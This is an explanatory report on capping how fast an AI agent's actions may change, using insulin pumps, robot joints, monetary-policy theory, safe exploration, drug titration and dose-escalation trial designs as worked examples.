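# Limiting how fast an AI agent may change its actions in high-stakes settings

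## What does it mean to limit how fast an agent changes its actions?

A rate limit is a cap on how much an agent's action may change from one step to the next. Engineers put these caps on robot joints and aircraft control surfaces, hospitals program related limits into drug pumps, and researchers now add them to decision rules that computers learn from data. A rate limit alone restricts how quickly the agent can reach a setting, not which settings it can eventually reach.

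Several fields developed this idea separately. In actuator engineering, the limit originates in the hardware. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, attribute it to motor inertia, amplifier bandwidth and transmission stiffness, and warn that a faster command may not be carried out, may trip the overcurrent protection or may ruin the joint. In drug dosing, clinicians use titration, adjusting a dose in steps and watching the response between them. Clinicians following the instructions in Pfizer's *norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP*, for example, start this blood-pressure drug at 8 to 12 micrograms a minute, assess the patient and then adjust the dose. Control theorists use a related idea, the control barrier function, which measures how safe a system's current state is, and they limit how fast that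 measure may fall.

### An agent with a pump

In intensive care, a computer program might control the pump that delivers a patient's insulin. Every hour the program reads the patient's condition, chooses a dose and sends it to the pump. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated choices, the program is the agent, the patient's condition is the state, the dose is the action, and the rule that turns a state into an action is the policy. The reward is a number that scores each hour's result, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over many hours. Each dose changes the condition in which the policy has to choose the next one, and *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* describes dosing as a chain of linked choices.

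Similar systems already exist. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong et al., 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a policy trained on the records of 5,228 patients. Its state has more than 70 features, including glucose readings from up to four earlier hours, and its action is the amount of insulin for the hour. The reward is highest, at +0.2, when blood glucose is between 140 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and drops to −1 below 70 or from 220 upwards. GLUCOSE recommends doses but does not control a pump. The team tested it on past records and compared it with clinicians' judgement. *Transport physics‐informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps* (Chandran Suja, Detry et al., 2025) describes learned policies that did control real pumps, though with food dyes in place of the drugs and a spectrometer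 at the tip of the catheter in place of a patient.

### Two caps on one dose

Write a_t for the dose in hour t and a_(t−1) for the dose an hour earlier. A rate limit, which engineers also call a slew limit, requires

|a_t − a_(t−1)| ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest change allowed in one step. A magnitude limit requires

a_min ≤ a_t ≤ a_max,

whatever the previous dose was. GLUCOSE has a magnitude limit: Desman and colleagues cap it at 10 units an hour, a level that only 2.29% of the doses in their development records exceeded. They describe no cap on the change between hours. A move from 0 to 10 units in a single hour would therefore respect every stated bound, although the average dose in those records was 2.2 units.

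The simplest way to impose either limit is clipping, which replaces a forbidden request with the nearest allowed one. Suppose the dose ranges from 0, with the pump off, to 1, the most the pump can deliver. The previous dose was 0.2, the policy's new request is 0.9, and δ is 0.1. The allowed doses run from 0.1 to 0.3, so the pump delivers 0.3. If the request stays at 0.9, the dose rises by 0.1 an hour and reaches 0.9 in the seventh hour. A magnitude limit of 0.6 would instead let the dose jump to 0.6 at once but never go higher.

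| Hour | Requested | Delivered, rate limit only (δ = 0.1) | Delivered, magnitude limit only (0.6) | Delivered, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When both limits apply, the allowed doses run from the larger of a_min and a_(t−1) − δ to the smaller of a_max and a_(t−1) + δ. An agent with several actions can have a separate δ for each. Liao and colleagues report that the hip joints of the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, can move 2.2 times as fast as its ankles.

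The change has to be measured from the previous dose delivered, not the previous dose requested. MathWorks' *Rate Limiter*, a standard component in the Simulink engineering software, does this by comparing each new input with its own last output. If the pump had compared each request with the previous request, the second 0.9 in the table would have counted as no change and passed without being limited.

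The length of a step also matters, because δ limits the change per step. MathWorks instead states its limits per unit of time and multiplies them by the time elapsed. If the policy began to act every ten minutes and δ stayed the same, the dose could rise by 0.6 an hour instead of 0.1.

The first step also needs a starting value, because there is no previous action to compare it with. The default in the MathWorks component is zero. If a pump starts from zero and can change by at most δ = 0.1 per hour, it needs nine hours to reach 0.9, even if the first request is urgent.

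### Hard limits and soft penalties

Clipping imposes a hard limit that the agent cannot break. If the policy outputs 0.9, clipping changes it to an allowed value before it reaches the patient. Liao and colleagues get the same guarantee by building the limit into the policy's output, so that it outputs only allowed actions. They prove that their version respects both the rate limit and the magnitude limit at every step with probability 1.

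A soft penalty makes large changes costly during training and leaves them possible. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the basic form as

r′_t = r_t − λ‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖²,

where r_t is the ordinary reward, r′_t is the reward the agent trains on, and λ sets the price of a change. They use λ = 0.1. At that price a jump from 0.2 to 0.9 costs 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.049, while the same climb in seven steps of 0.1 costs 0.007 in all. Squaring the change is what makes the gradual route cheaper. But if the patient's glucose is high enough that the quick route earns more than 0.042 in extra reward, the agent does better by jumping, and training will push it that way. Once training is over the penalty has done its work, and nothing in the formula checks the doses that the finished policy sends out.

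Ahmed and colleagues also penalise changes in the rate of change. Their second-order penalty applies to a_t − 2a_(t−1) + a_(t−2), which is zero for a steady ramp such as 0.3, 0.4, 0.5. A policy trained this way can keep increasing its action in equal steps without incurring this penalty, so the penalty cannot replace a cap on the increase itself.

GLUCOSE places a soft penalty on the size of each insulin dose, not on how much the dose changes. Desman and colleagues subtract 0.001a_t² from the reward each hour, where a_t is the current dose, and they present the term as a way to discourage large overcorrections. An eight-unit dose lowers the reward by 0.064 whether the previous hour's dose was zero or eight units. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) does tie a penalty to the previous dose, and combines it with a constraint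 on the final mealtime dose that accounts for insulin still active in the body.

Hospital staff use some of these terms differently. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) describes pumps in which a "soft limit" is a warning that a clinician can override, while a "hard limit" requires the clinician to reprogram the infusion or bypass the safety software. The pumps also issue a "single-step rate change" alert when a new setting differs from the current one by more than a preset percentage. This is close to a rate limit, except that a person can dismiss it, and clinicians dismissed 97.8% of these alerts in a dataset of 13.7 million infusions (the researchers all work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer). "Rate" here means the flow of the drug, which is the action itself, so a cap on an infusion rate is a magnitude limit.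 The alert also depends on a percentage change. With a threshold of 50%, a dose of 0.2 can rise to 0.3 and a dose of 0.6 can rise to 0.9 without an alert, whereas a fixed δ allows the same step from any dose.

### Slow up, fast down

Nothing obliges the two directions to share one limit. The MathWorks component has separate settings for rising and falling signals, and in the notation above an asymmetric limit reads

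−δ_down ≤ a_t − a_(t−1) ≤ δ_up.

There is a clear case for making δ_down larger than δ_up in an insulin pump, because too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and a pump that has delivered too much should be able to stop quickly. With a symmetric δ of 0.1, a pump running at 0.9 takes nine hours to switch off. With δ_up = 0.1 and δ_down = 1, it can switch off in the next hour but can still increase its dose by at most 0.1 per hour. The controller in *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) applies a similar logic by adjusting the bounds on the dose itself. It tightens them as glucose gets lower and suspends delivery promptly when glucose is low or falling fast.

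"Slow up, fast down" applies to insulin more than to drugs in general. In its norepinephrine label, Pfizer advises reducing the flow gradually and avoiding abrupt withdrawal, but a large δ_down would permit abrupt withdrawal. For some drugs, fast changes are dangerous in both directions, so whoever sets the limits has to know which directions are dangerous for the drug in use.

### Why the previous dose belongs in the state

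Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. This property is useful because, as *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains, when it holds, the best policy that looks only at the current state is as good as the best policy that looks at the entire history.

A rate limit breaks the Markov property unless the designer accounts for it. Suppose two patients have identical readings, but one received a dose of 0.2 in the last hour and the other received 0.8. If the policy selects 0.9 for both and δ is 0.1, the first patient gets 0.3 and the second gets 0.9. The doses differ because each depends on the previous dose, which the state does not include. A soft penalty causes the same problem through the reward, which now also depends on the previous dose.

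Liao and colleagues restore the Markov property by adding the last dose to the state. Their augmented state is s̃_t = (s_t, a_(t−1)), where s_t is the patient's condition and a_(t−1) is the last dose delivered. In their proof, the next augmented state is (s_(t+1), a_t). Its first part depends on s_t and a_t, as it did without the limit, and its second part is the dose just chosen. Neither part requires anything older, so the Markov property holds again, provided it held for the patient's condition to begin with. Ahmed and colleagues store three past actions instead of one because their third-order penalty, on what engineers call jerk, depends on the actions from the previous three steps. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) had already added past actions to the state for the same reason in a tank-control problem.

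A rate-limited version of a system like GLUCOSE would need the insulin dose itself as an added input. One of the inputs that Desman and colleagues describe is the ratio of each hour's glucose change to that hour's insulin dose. One can usually calculate the dose from this ratio and the glucose change, but if glucose stayed flat that hour, the ratio is zero whatever the dose.

Adding the last dose to the state also turns the rate limit into a type of problem that researchers already study. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) considers decision problems in which the set of allowed actions depends on the state. With a rate limit, that set is an interval of doses that depends on the last dose and moves every hour.

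### Trust regions and throttles

Machine learning has another limit on change that sounds similar, called a trust region, which restricts how far the policy may move from one training update to the next. The notation is similar too. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) writes δ for the radius of the trust region in TRPO, a training method from 2015, where δ bounds a statistical distance between the old policy and the new one. PPO, the 2017 method that simplified TRPO, also has a "clip" in its formula. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it for language models, PPO divides the probability that the new policy gives to an action by the probability the old policy gave it, then clips the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

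Suppose the old dosing policy chose "deliver 0.9" with probability 0.10 in some state, and ε is 0.2. If that dose turned out better than expected, the training formula gives no further credit for raising its probability beyond 0.12. The size of the dose does not enter into it, nor does the dose of the hour before. (The clip is a loose limit even on its own terms: according to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), it does not strictly bound the ratio.)

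Limiting how fast the policy changes does not limit how fast its actions change, or vice versa. A policy that has not changed for a year may still raise the dose from 0.2 to 0.9 in an hour because the patient's readings changed. A hospital could also replace the whole policy overnight while a clip on the pump kept every hourly change in dose to at most 0.1. Liao and colleagues note that PPO by itself does not handle constraints on actions, so a designer who wants a rate limit has to add one.

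A throttle caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time, regardless of their size. An insulin pump limited to one change an hour could still go from 0 to 1 in a single change. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* describes an automatic pump for remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid, that combines a throttle with both of the other caps. The pump runs on fixed rules instead of a learned policy. An ordinary adjustment changes the infusion by 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the infusion stays between 0.1 and 1.2, and the pump waits ten seconds between changes. Crossing the full range therefore takes 110 adjustments and a little over 18 minutes. The one exception to the step size is a ten-second burst that adds twice the current flow plus 0.0375. At the lowest setting, a burst adds 0.2375, nearly 24 ordinary steps at once, although the ten-second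 wait still applies afterward. For software agents, whose actions are often messages or file operations with no natural size, a throttle may be the only one of these caps that applies directly.

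## Why should smaller steps be safer?

People usually give one of two arguments for limiting an agent's steps. The first is that a rate limit gives people time to notice a fault before the action has changed much. The second is that when nobody knows exactly how strong an action's effect will be, a smaller action risks a smaller mistake.

### Time to notice

Suppose an insulin pump is delivering a safe dose when a sensor sticks, and from that hour on the policy requests the most harmful dose it can. A nurse notices the fault after T hours. Let A be the width of the dose range, and assume the harm in any hour is at most a constant L times the difference between the delivered dose and the safe dose.

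Without a rate limit, the dose can move a distance A in the first hour and stay there, so the harm is at most LAT. With a limit of δ, the dose is at most δ away in the first hour, 2δ in the second, and so on. It needs n = A/δ hours to cross the whole range. For any T up to n, the harm before the nurse notices is at most

L(δ + 2δ + … + Tδ) = LδT(T + 1)/2.

With L = 1, A = 1, δ = 0.1 and T = 10, that comes to 5.5, compared with 10 without a limit. If the nurse notices after two hours, the figures are 0.3 and 2. The limit therefore helps most, proportionally, when detection is quick. After hour n the dose may be at the far end of the range, and the limit then gives no further benefit however long the fault lasts.

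But the nurse still has to bring the dose back. If the same limit applies on the way down, the dose passes through (T − 1)δ, (T − 2)δ and so on before it is safe again. This adds at most LδT(T − 1)/2, so the total is at most LδT². At T = n this equals LAT, the same as for a pump with no limit that returns to the safe dose as soon as the nurse notices.

| Hours until the nurse notices | Total harm, no limit | Limit on the way up, immediate return | Same limit both ways |
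|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 20 |

So in this worst case, a symmetric limit does not reduce the total harm from a fault that lasts n hours or longer, because the slow descent adds exactly as much harm as the slow climb avoids. An immediate return avoids that added harm, which is the reason for "slow up, fast down". Part of this benefit is probably unavailable for a drug such as norepinephrine, which clinicians should withdraw gradually.

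A smaller δ would also help. At δ = 0.05, crossing the range takes 20 hours, and a ten-hour fault causes a loss of at most 5, even with the same limit in both directions. But every legitimate change of dose also takes twice as long.

### Uncertainty about the effect

The second argument comes from monetary economics. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked how strongly a policymaker should act without knowing how much the action will do. Write u for the action, b for its effect per unit and y = bu for the result. The policymaker wants y to equal a target y\*, knows that b has mean μ and variance σ², and wants the smallest expected squared miss:

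E[(bu − y\*)²] = (μu − y\*)² + σ²u².

The first term on the right is the average miss, squared. The second is the spread of the results, and it grows with the square of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = μy\* / (μ² + σ²).

A policymaker who was sure of the effect would choose y\*/μ. An uncertain policymaker would multiply that action by μ²/(μ² + σ²), which is below 1 whenever σ is above zero.

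Suppose clinicians want a patient's glucose to fall by 80 milligrams per decilitre, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Two units would hit the target on average. Brainard's formula gives 1.6 units, which lowers glucose by only 64 on average but reduces the expected squared miss from 1,600 to 1,280, because the smaller dose has a less variable effect. Barlevy describes the same trade-off in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, where the policymaker accepts missing the target on average in return for less volatility. He also points out that noise in the outcome that doesn't depend on the action leaves the best action unchanged.

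Central bankers call the idea of taking smaller steps when their effects are uncertain the Brainard principle. To illustrate it, Banque de France cites Jerome Powell, who as chair of the US Federal Reserve compared it to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine when unsure how strong it is.

Brainard's result concerns how large an action should be, though, not how fast it should change. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, distinguishes the two, using "caution" for a smaller cumulative response. In this report's terms, caution resembles a magnitude limit and gradualism a rate limit. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* connects them by extending Brainard's model over time. It finds that gradual adjustment is optimal, and in the simplest case the policymaker closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in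 each period.

Brainard's reasoning supports shrinking every change by the same fraction, whereas a rate limit shrinks only changes larger than δ. With the insulin numbers above, the fraction is 0.8, so a planned increase of 0.7 becomes 0.56 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.04. A rate limit of δ = 0.1 would cut the first increase to 0.1 and leave the second at 0.05. Brainard's reasoning also doesn't justify any particular value of δ.

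### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Brainard's policymaker is unsure how strong the action's effect will be, but other kinds of uncertainty can favor larger steps. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) found that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively, because a strong response reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other parameters in the model dampened the response, as Brainard would have expected.

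Barlevy gives a simple model of the persistence case. In each period, a disturbance x equals ρ times its previous value plus fresh noise, and the policymaker offsets it in advance by a fixed multiple a of that previous value. If ρ were known, the best a would be ρ itself. Suppose instead that ρ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The best a is then about 0.82, well above the midpoint of 0.7. Disturbances last longer and grow larger when ρ is 0.9, so responding too weakly in that case does more harm than responding too strongly when ρ is 0.5.

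*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for the euro area. It finds that high uncertainty about how wages, profits and prices behave calls for raising interest rates earlier.

Robust control, an engineering method that picks the policy with the least bad worst case without using probabilities, poses a separate challenge. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy under Model Uncertainty*, applied it to a two-equation model of the US economy. In most cases, the robust rules were more aggressive than the rules that would be best if the model were exactly right. One raised the interest rate by 6.41 points for each point of inflation, compared with 1.5 in the benchmark rule that the economist John Taylor suggested in 1993. Onatski and Stock's explanation is that the worst case for a central bank is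 an economy that is unstable when left alone and barely responds to policy, where a rule that responds weakly to inflation fails badly.

Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour strong action, however. Barlevy applied it to Brainard's own problem and got answers that depend on the range of possible effects. Take the insulin example again:

- If a unit lowers glucose by somewhere between 20 and 60, the worst-case dose is 2 units, the same as with no uncertainty.
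- If the range is 20 to 100, it falls to 1.33 units, because the drug might be far stronger than expected.
- If the drug might *raise* glucose, the answer is to give none.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen likewise found that robust rules were more aggressive against some kinds of error in their model of the US economy and less aggressive against misspecified dynamics. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), Barlevy concludes that the early aggressive results came from the economies those papers modelled, not from worst-case reasoning itself.

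Whether smaller steps are safer seems to depend on whether doing little is itself safe. In Brainard's model, u = 0 exposes the policymaker to no risk from b, so every step away from zero adds some. In Onatski and Stock's worst case, the economy gets worse by itself, and a restrained policymaker lets that happen. A patient whose glucose is steady looks more like Brainard's case, while one whose glucose is climbing fast may look more like Onatski and Stock's. An agent's designer therefore can't tell from the amount of uncertainty alone whether smaller steps are safer.

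### Expanding outward from a safe start

A fixed δ also doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. Researchers in safe exploration, the problem of trying new actions without causing harm, have worked on algorithms that base the size of each expansion on the evidence. Sui and colleagues published one, SafeOpt, in 2015.

SafeOpt looks for the best setting of some input, such as a dose, when each setting has an unknown safety score and only scores of at least h are acceptable. It starts from settings that people already know to be safe. It also assumes a Lipschitz condition, which means that the score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between settings. (The harm bound above used the same idea.) *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) sets out the steps. From the tests so far, the algorithm computes a range of plausible scores for every setting.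 It then adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible score at x and d is the distance between the two. Finally it picks the next setting to test from inside the safe set, choosing among those that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow, and it takes the one with the widest range of plausible scores.

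Suppose h = 0, L = 2, and the lowest plausible score at a dose of 0.2 is 0.3. Every dose up to 0.35 must then be safe, because the score can fall by at most 0.3 over a distance of 0.15. If a test at 0.35 gives a lowest plausible score of 0.1, the safe set grows by only another 0.05. The expansions shrink as the safety margin does, while a fixed δ stays the same size. However, SafeOpt doesn't limit the change between consecutive actions, so it can test 0.35 right after 0.05 if both are in the safe set.

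The guarantee depends heavily on L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists a known L among the assumptions and notes that some popular variants compute the safe set without it. If the true L in the example were 4, the evidence at 0.2 would guarantee safety only for doses up to 0.275, and a test at 0.35 could do harm.

Small expansions can also leave the best setting out of reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the goal as finding the best setting within the largest safe set reachable from the starting point. If a better dose lies on the far side of an unsafe gap, the algorithm never reaches it. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which uses SafeOpt to tune robot controllers, treats the best setting that can be certified as safe from the starting set as the most any safe method could achieve. SafeOpt can also waste tests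 because, according to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), it expands in all directions, including those where the existing evidence suggests the settings are worse.

A safe destination isn't enough for a moving system, because a robot may reach a harmless position from which it can't get back. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) deals with this by limiting exploration to states that the system can both reach and return from.

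### What a limit costs when the best action moves

In *Online Convex Optimization with Ramp Constraints*, Badiei, Li and Wierman studied an agent that has to keep up with changing costs under a rate limit, which power engineers call a ramp constraint. The problem is easy without the limit, because the agent sees the current cost function and can take the action with the lowest cost at each step. Under the limit, a low-cost action now can leave the agent too far from the action it needs next. They therefore let the agent see the true costs for W steps, including the current one.

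Their algorithm makes several plans with staggered starting times and averages them. They compare its cost with that of an ideal planner who knows the whole future and obeys the same limit. They report that when the range of actions is bounded, the gap grows at most in proportion to the length of the run divided by the window length W. When the range is unbounded, the gap can grow with the square of the run's length. The benefit of a longer window is uncertain because the bound also contains a multiplier that can grow with W under their second theorem.

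They also simulated three power plants meeting electricity demand in Ontario. When the plants could change their output by more than 10% of their range per step, the algorithm did as well as the ideal planner. It fell furthest behind the planner at a limit of 0.9%, because a tight limit makes an early mistake slow to correct. A limit can still hurt performance when the algorithm matches the planner. At a limit of zero, the two match because neither can change the plants' output, so the plants can't follow demand at all.

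The cost looks quite different when the best action stays put and the agent only has to find it. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, analysed an agent that learns an unknown reward by trying actions, where every block of w consecutive actions has to satisfy a constraint. They measure its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the reward from the start. Their bound, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

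d√T + τd + w,

where T is now the number of steps in the whole run, d is the number of dimensions of the action and τ is the most steps that a switch between two steady actions can need. For a rate limit on consecutive actions, where w = 2, their bound on τ is the width of the action range divided by the limit, rounded up. That is the n from the pump example. With δ = 0.1, a switch takes at most ten steps.

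Only the first term in the bound grows with the length of the run. The rate limit affects the bound through τ, in a term that doesn't grow, and the algorithm keeps that term small by switching rarely. A limit may therefore reduce performance only slightly over a long run in a stable setting. When the objective keeps changing, as in Badiei and colleagues' problem, the limit may hurt performance repeatedly. Hosseini and colleagues also show that some constraints make learning impossible, because an agent that starts at one steady action can never reach a better one without violating them.

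*Online Convex Optimization with Continuous Switching Constraint* (2021) considers a limit on the total amount of change over the whole run, rather than on each step. An agent under this limit could use much of it in one large jump. That might suit an emergency, but it would remove the time that a per-step limit allows for noticing a problem.

### The premises

The argument that smaller steps give people time to notice harm depends on harm growing smoothly with the action. Suppose instead that doses up to 0.35 above the safe one do no harm and anything higher is fatal. With δ = 0.1, the patient is unharmed for three hours and dies in the fourth. The limit still delays the death by three hours, but during that time there is no sign of harm to prompt anyone to intervene.

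It also assumes that people observe the problem in time, and the calculation treated T as fixed, which it often won't be. Suppose the nurse notices only when the dose is at least 0.5 from the safe one. The nurse then notices an unlimited jump across the whole range within an hour, after 1 unit of harm. With δ = 0.1, the nurse notices in the fifth hour, after up to 1.5 units. With δ = 0.05, it takes ten hours and the harm is up to 2.75 units. Here smaller steps do more harm before anyone notices, because they are harder to see. A limit works best alongside a monitor that can detect small departures, or a schedule of checks that doesn't wait for a large one.

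The third premise is that people can undo the change. The harm bound covers only the harm done before the dose returns to its safe value, which makes sense only if the patient recovers when the dose does. If each step causes permanent damage, returning quickly prevents further damage but does not repair the damage already done.

Finally, the starting action has to be safe and stay safe. If a patient on a dose of 0.2 suddenly needs 0.9, the old dose becomes dangerous. A pump with δ = 0.1 takes seven hours to reach the new dose and, at L = 1, may allow 2.1 units of harm on the way. The limit causes all of this harm, because an unlimited pump can correct the dose at once.

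## What does drug titration show about changing doses gradually?

Doctors titrate a drug because they rarely know in advance how much a patient needs, and because a new dose takes time to have its full effect. Both problems involve the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. Therapeutics Initiative (2023), a drug-information group at the University of British Columbia, warns that half-lives can vary substantially, though the average helps predict how long most drugs will act.

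The half-life also determines how long a doctor has to wait to see what a dose does. When a patient receives a drug at a constant rate, the level in the blood rises until the body removes the drug as fast as it arrives. Each half-life closes half of the remaining gap. If h is the half-life, the level after time t is

final level × (1 − 2^(−t/h)),

which gives 50% of the final level after one half-life, 75% after two and 97% after five. Doctors therefore usually allow about five half-lives for a dose to level off.

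### Raising the dose too soon

Suppose a drug has a half-life of one day, the target level is 10, and levels above 12 are toxic. A steady dose of 1 unit an hour would eventually bring the level to 10. The doctor happens to start at this dose without knowing it is the right one. Each morning the doctor measures the level and, if it is below 10, raises the dose by 0.5 units an hour.

| Day | Level measured | Dose from then on | Level that dose leads to |
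|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 1.5 | 15 |

The doctor makes one increase and stops as soon as the patient reaches the target, but the level still becomes toxic two days after the increase. Steps of 0.1 would reduce the overshoot but not prevent it. The doctor would raise the dose twice, measure 10 on day 3, and leave the patient on a dose that eventually raises the level to 12. A doctor who waited five days before the first adjustment would measure 9.7 and see that the starting dose was about right.

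How long to wait between dose changes depends heavily on the drug. Norepinephrine has a half-life of about two and a half minutes, so its level in the blood settles within a quarter of an hour of a change in infusion rate, and a nurse can try several rates in one morning. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, has a half-life of about a week and takes about five weeks to settle. A rule that allowed one small increase a day would be far too slow for norepinephrine, but would allow about 35 increases in levothyroxine before the effect of the first had levelled off.

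A doctor who judges by a drug's effect instead of its level can underestimate how much of the drug is still in the patient's body. Therapeutics Initiative describes how fat-soluble drugs such as fentanyl and propofol pass quickly into the brain and then move into body fat, so the effect wears off while most of the drug remains in the body.

### How cancer trials choose the next dose

Early-phase cancer trials have formal rules for raising doses cautiously. Their usual aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which serious side effects are acceptably rare. Doses change mostly between patients, so what happens to one patient determines the dose for the next.

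In the traditional 3+3 design, researchers give three patients the lowest dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and researchers raise it only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at any dose have serious side effects, researchers stop raising the dose and normally take the one below as the maximum tolerated dose.

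This limits the step to one dose level, but it is a weak test of each level. If a dose harms a fraction p of patients, the chance of moving up from it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

Under the rule-based 3+3 design used in cancer trials, the chance of moving to a higher dose is 49% when the current dose harms 30% of patients, and still 17% when it harms half of them. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* also criticises rule-based designs because their recommendations depend only on the current dose and don't use what the trial has shown about the relationship between dose and toxicity.

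The continual reassessment method uses all of the results. Researchers begin with a mathematical curve relating dose to toxicity, update it after each patient or group, and give the next patient the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a chosen target. The calculation does not limit the size of each increase, so a few good results could raise the recommended dose by several levels. Some researchers therefore add a rule against skipping untested doses. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* describes this rule and another common precaution, starting below the dose researchers expect to be right. In the Viola trial, which tested a drug combination for relapsed leukaemia, the researchers expected the fourth of seven doses to be the maximum tolerated one and started at the third.

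Coherence, a condition that the statistician Ying Kuen Cheung introduced, restricts the direction of the step instead of its size. Write x_n for the dose that patient n receives, and let y_n = 1 if that patient has a toxic response. *On the coherence of model-based dose-finding designs for drug combination trials* defines coherence in escalation as

Pr(x_(n+1) > x_n | y_n = 1) = 0.

In a coherent dose-finding trial, the dose never goes up immediately after a patient has a toxic response, or down immediately after a patient tolerates it. A plain rate limit guarantees neither, since it would allow a small increase after a patient had been badly harmed. Cheung proved that the continual reassessment method is coherent when the trial starts at the dose the researchers expect to be right. Most other set-ups are coherent too, but *How to design a dose-finding study* recommends checking this in simulations.

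A fourth approach, escalation with overdose control, gives each patient the dose whose probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose equals a chosen bound (Wheeler, 2016, *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials*). Suppose the bound is 25%, and the evidence so far puts the maximum tolerated dose at 100 milligrams with a standard deviation of 40 (treating the uncertainty as a bell curve). The next patient gets 73 milligrams. If more data halve the standard deviation and leave the estimate at 100, the dose rises to 87. As in SafeOpt, the size of the step depends on the evidence.

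Some researchers let the bound rise during the trial, because a fixed one can keep doses low for a long time. This can break coherence. In the example, suppose a toxic response lowers the estimate from 100 to 97 but the bound rises on schedule from 25% to 30%. The next dose is then 76 milligrams, which is higher than the dose that caused the toxic response. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* found such increases in simulations. When doses could take any value, the increases averaged 3.5 milligrams per square metre of body surface. When doses came in fixed levels, the increases were much rarer, occurring in at most 0.02% of cases, but each one raised the dose by 50 milligrams per square metre.

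All of these rules work best when side effects appear quickly. If harm takes weeks, the most recent patient may look fine only because it is too early to tell. *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity* states that coherence in escalation then has no practical interpretation. Under its method, the longer the previous patient has gone without a toxic response, the higher the next dose researchers may give.

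### The cap on sodium correction

The best-tested rate limit in medicine is probably the one on how fast doctors raise sodium in patients with hyponatremia, or low blood sodium. A healthy level is 135 to 145 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and researchers usually call hyponatremia severe at about 120 or below. Low sodium lets water into the brain, which can swell. If the shortage has lasted more than about two days, brain cells have adapted by shedding dissolved substances, and a sudden return to normal sodium pulls water out of them.

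The resulting injury is osmotic demyelination, in which nerve fibres lose their insulating sheath. *Treatment Guidelines for Hyponatremia* (Sterns, Rondon-Berrios and colleagues, 2023) reviews animal experiments in which a rapid rise in sodium damaged the brain's supporting cells within hours. In patients, symptoms typically begin two to six days after the correction, often after the patient has seemed to improve, and can include paralysis and difficulty speaking or swallowing. There is usually nothing to notice until the correction is over, so the previous section's "time to notice" argument is of little use here, and doctors have to rely on a limit worked out from earlier patients.

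The usual limits, as Sterns and colleagues give them, are:

- **European guidelines:** a rise of at most 10 mmol/L in the first day and 8 in each day after that.
- **A US and Irish expert panel, ordinary risk:** at most 10 to 12 in any 24 hours and 18 in any 48 hours, with a minimum of 4 to 8 a day.
- **The same panel, high risk:** at most 8 in any 24 hours, with a minimum of 4 to 6 a day. This group includes patients with a sodium of 105 or less, alcohol use disorder, malnutrition, low potassium or advanced liver disease.

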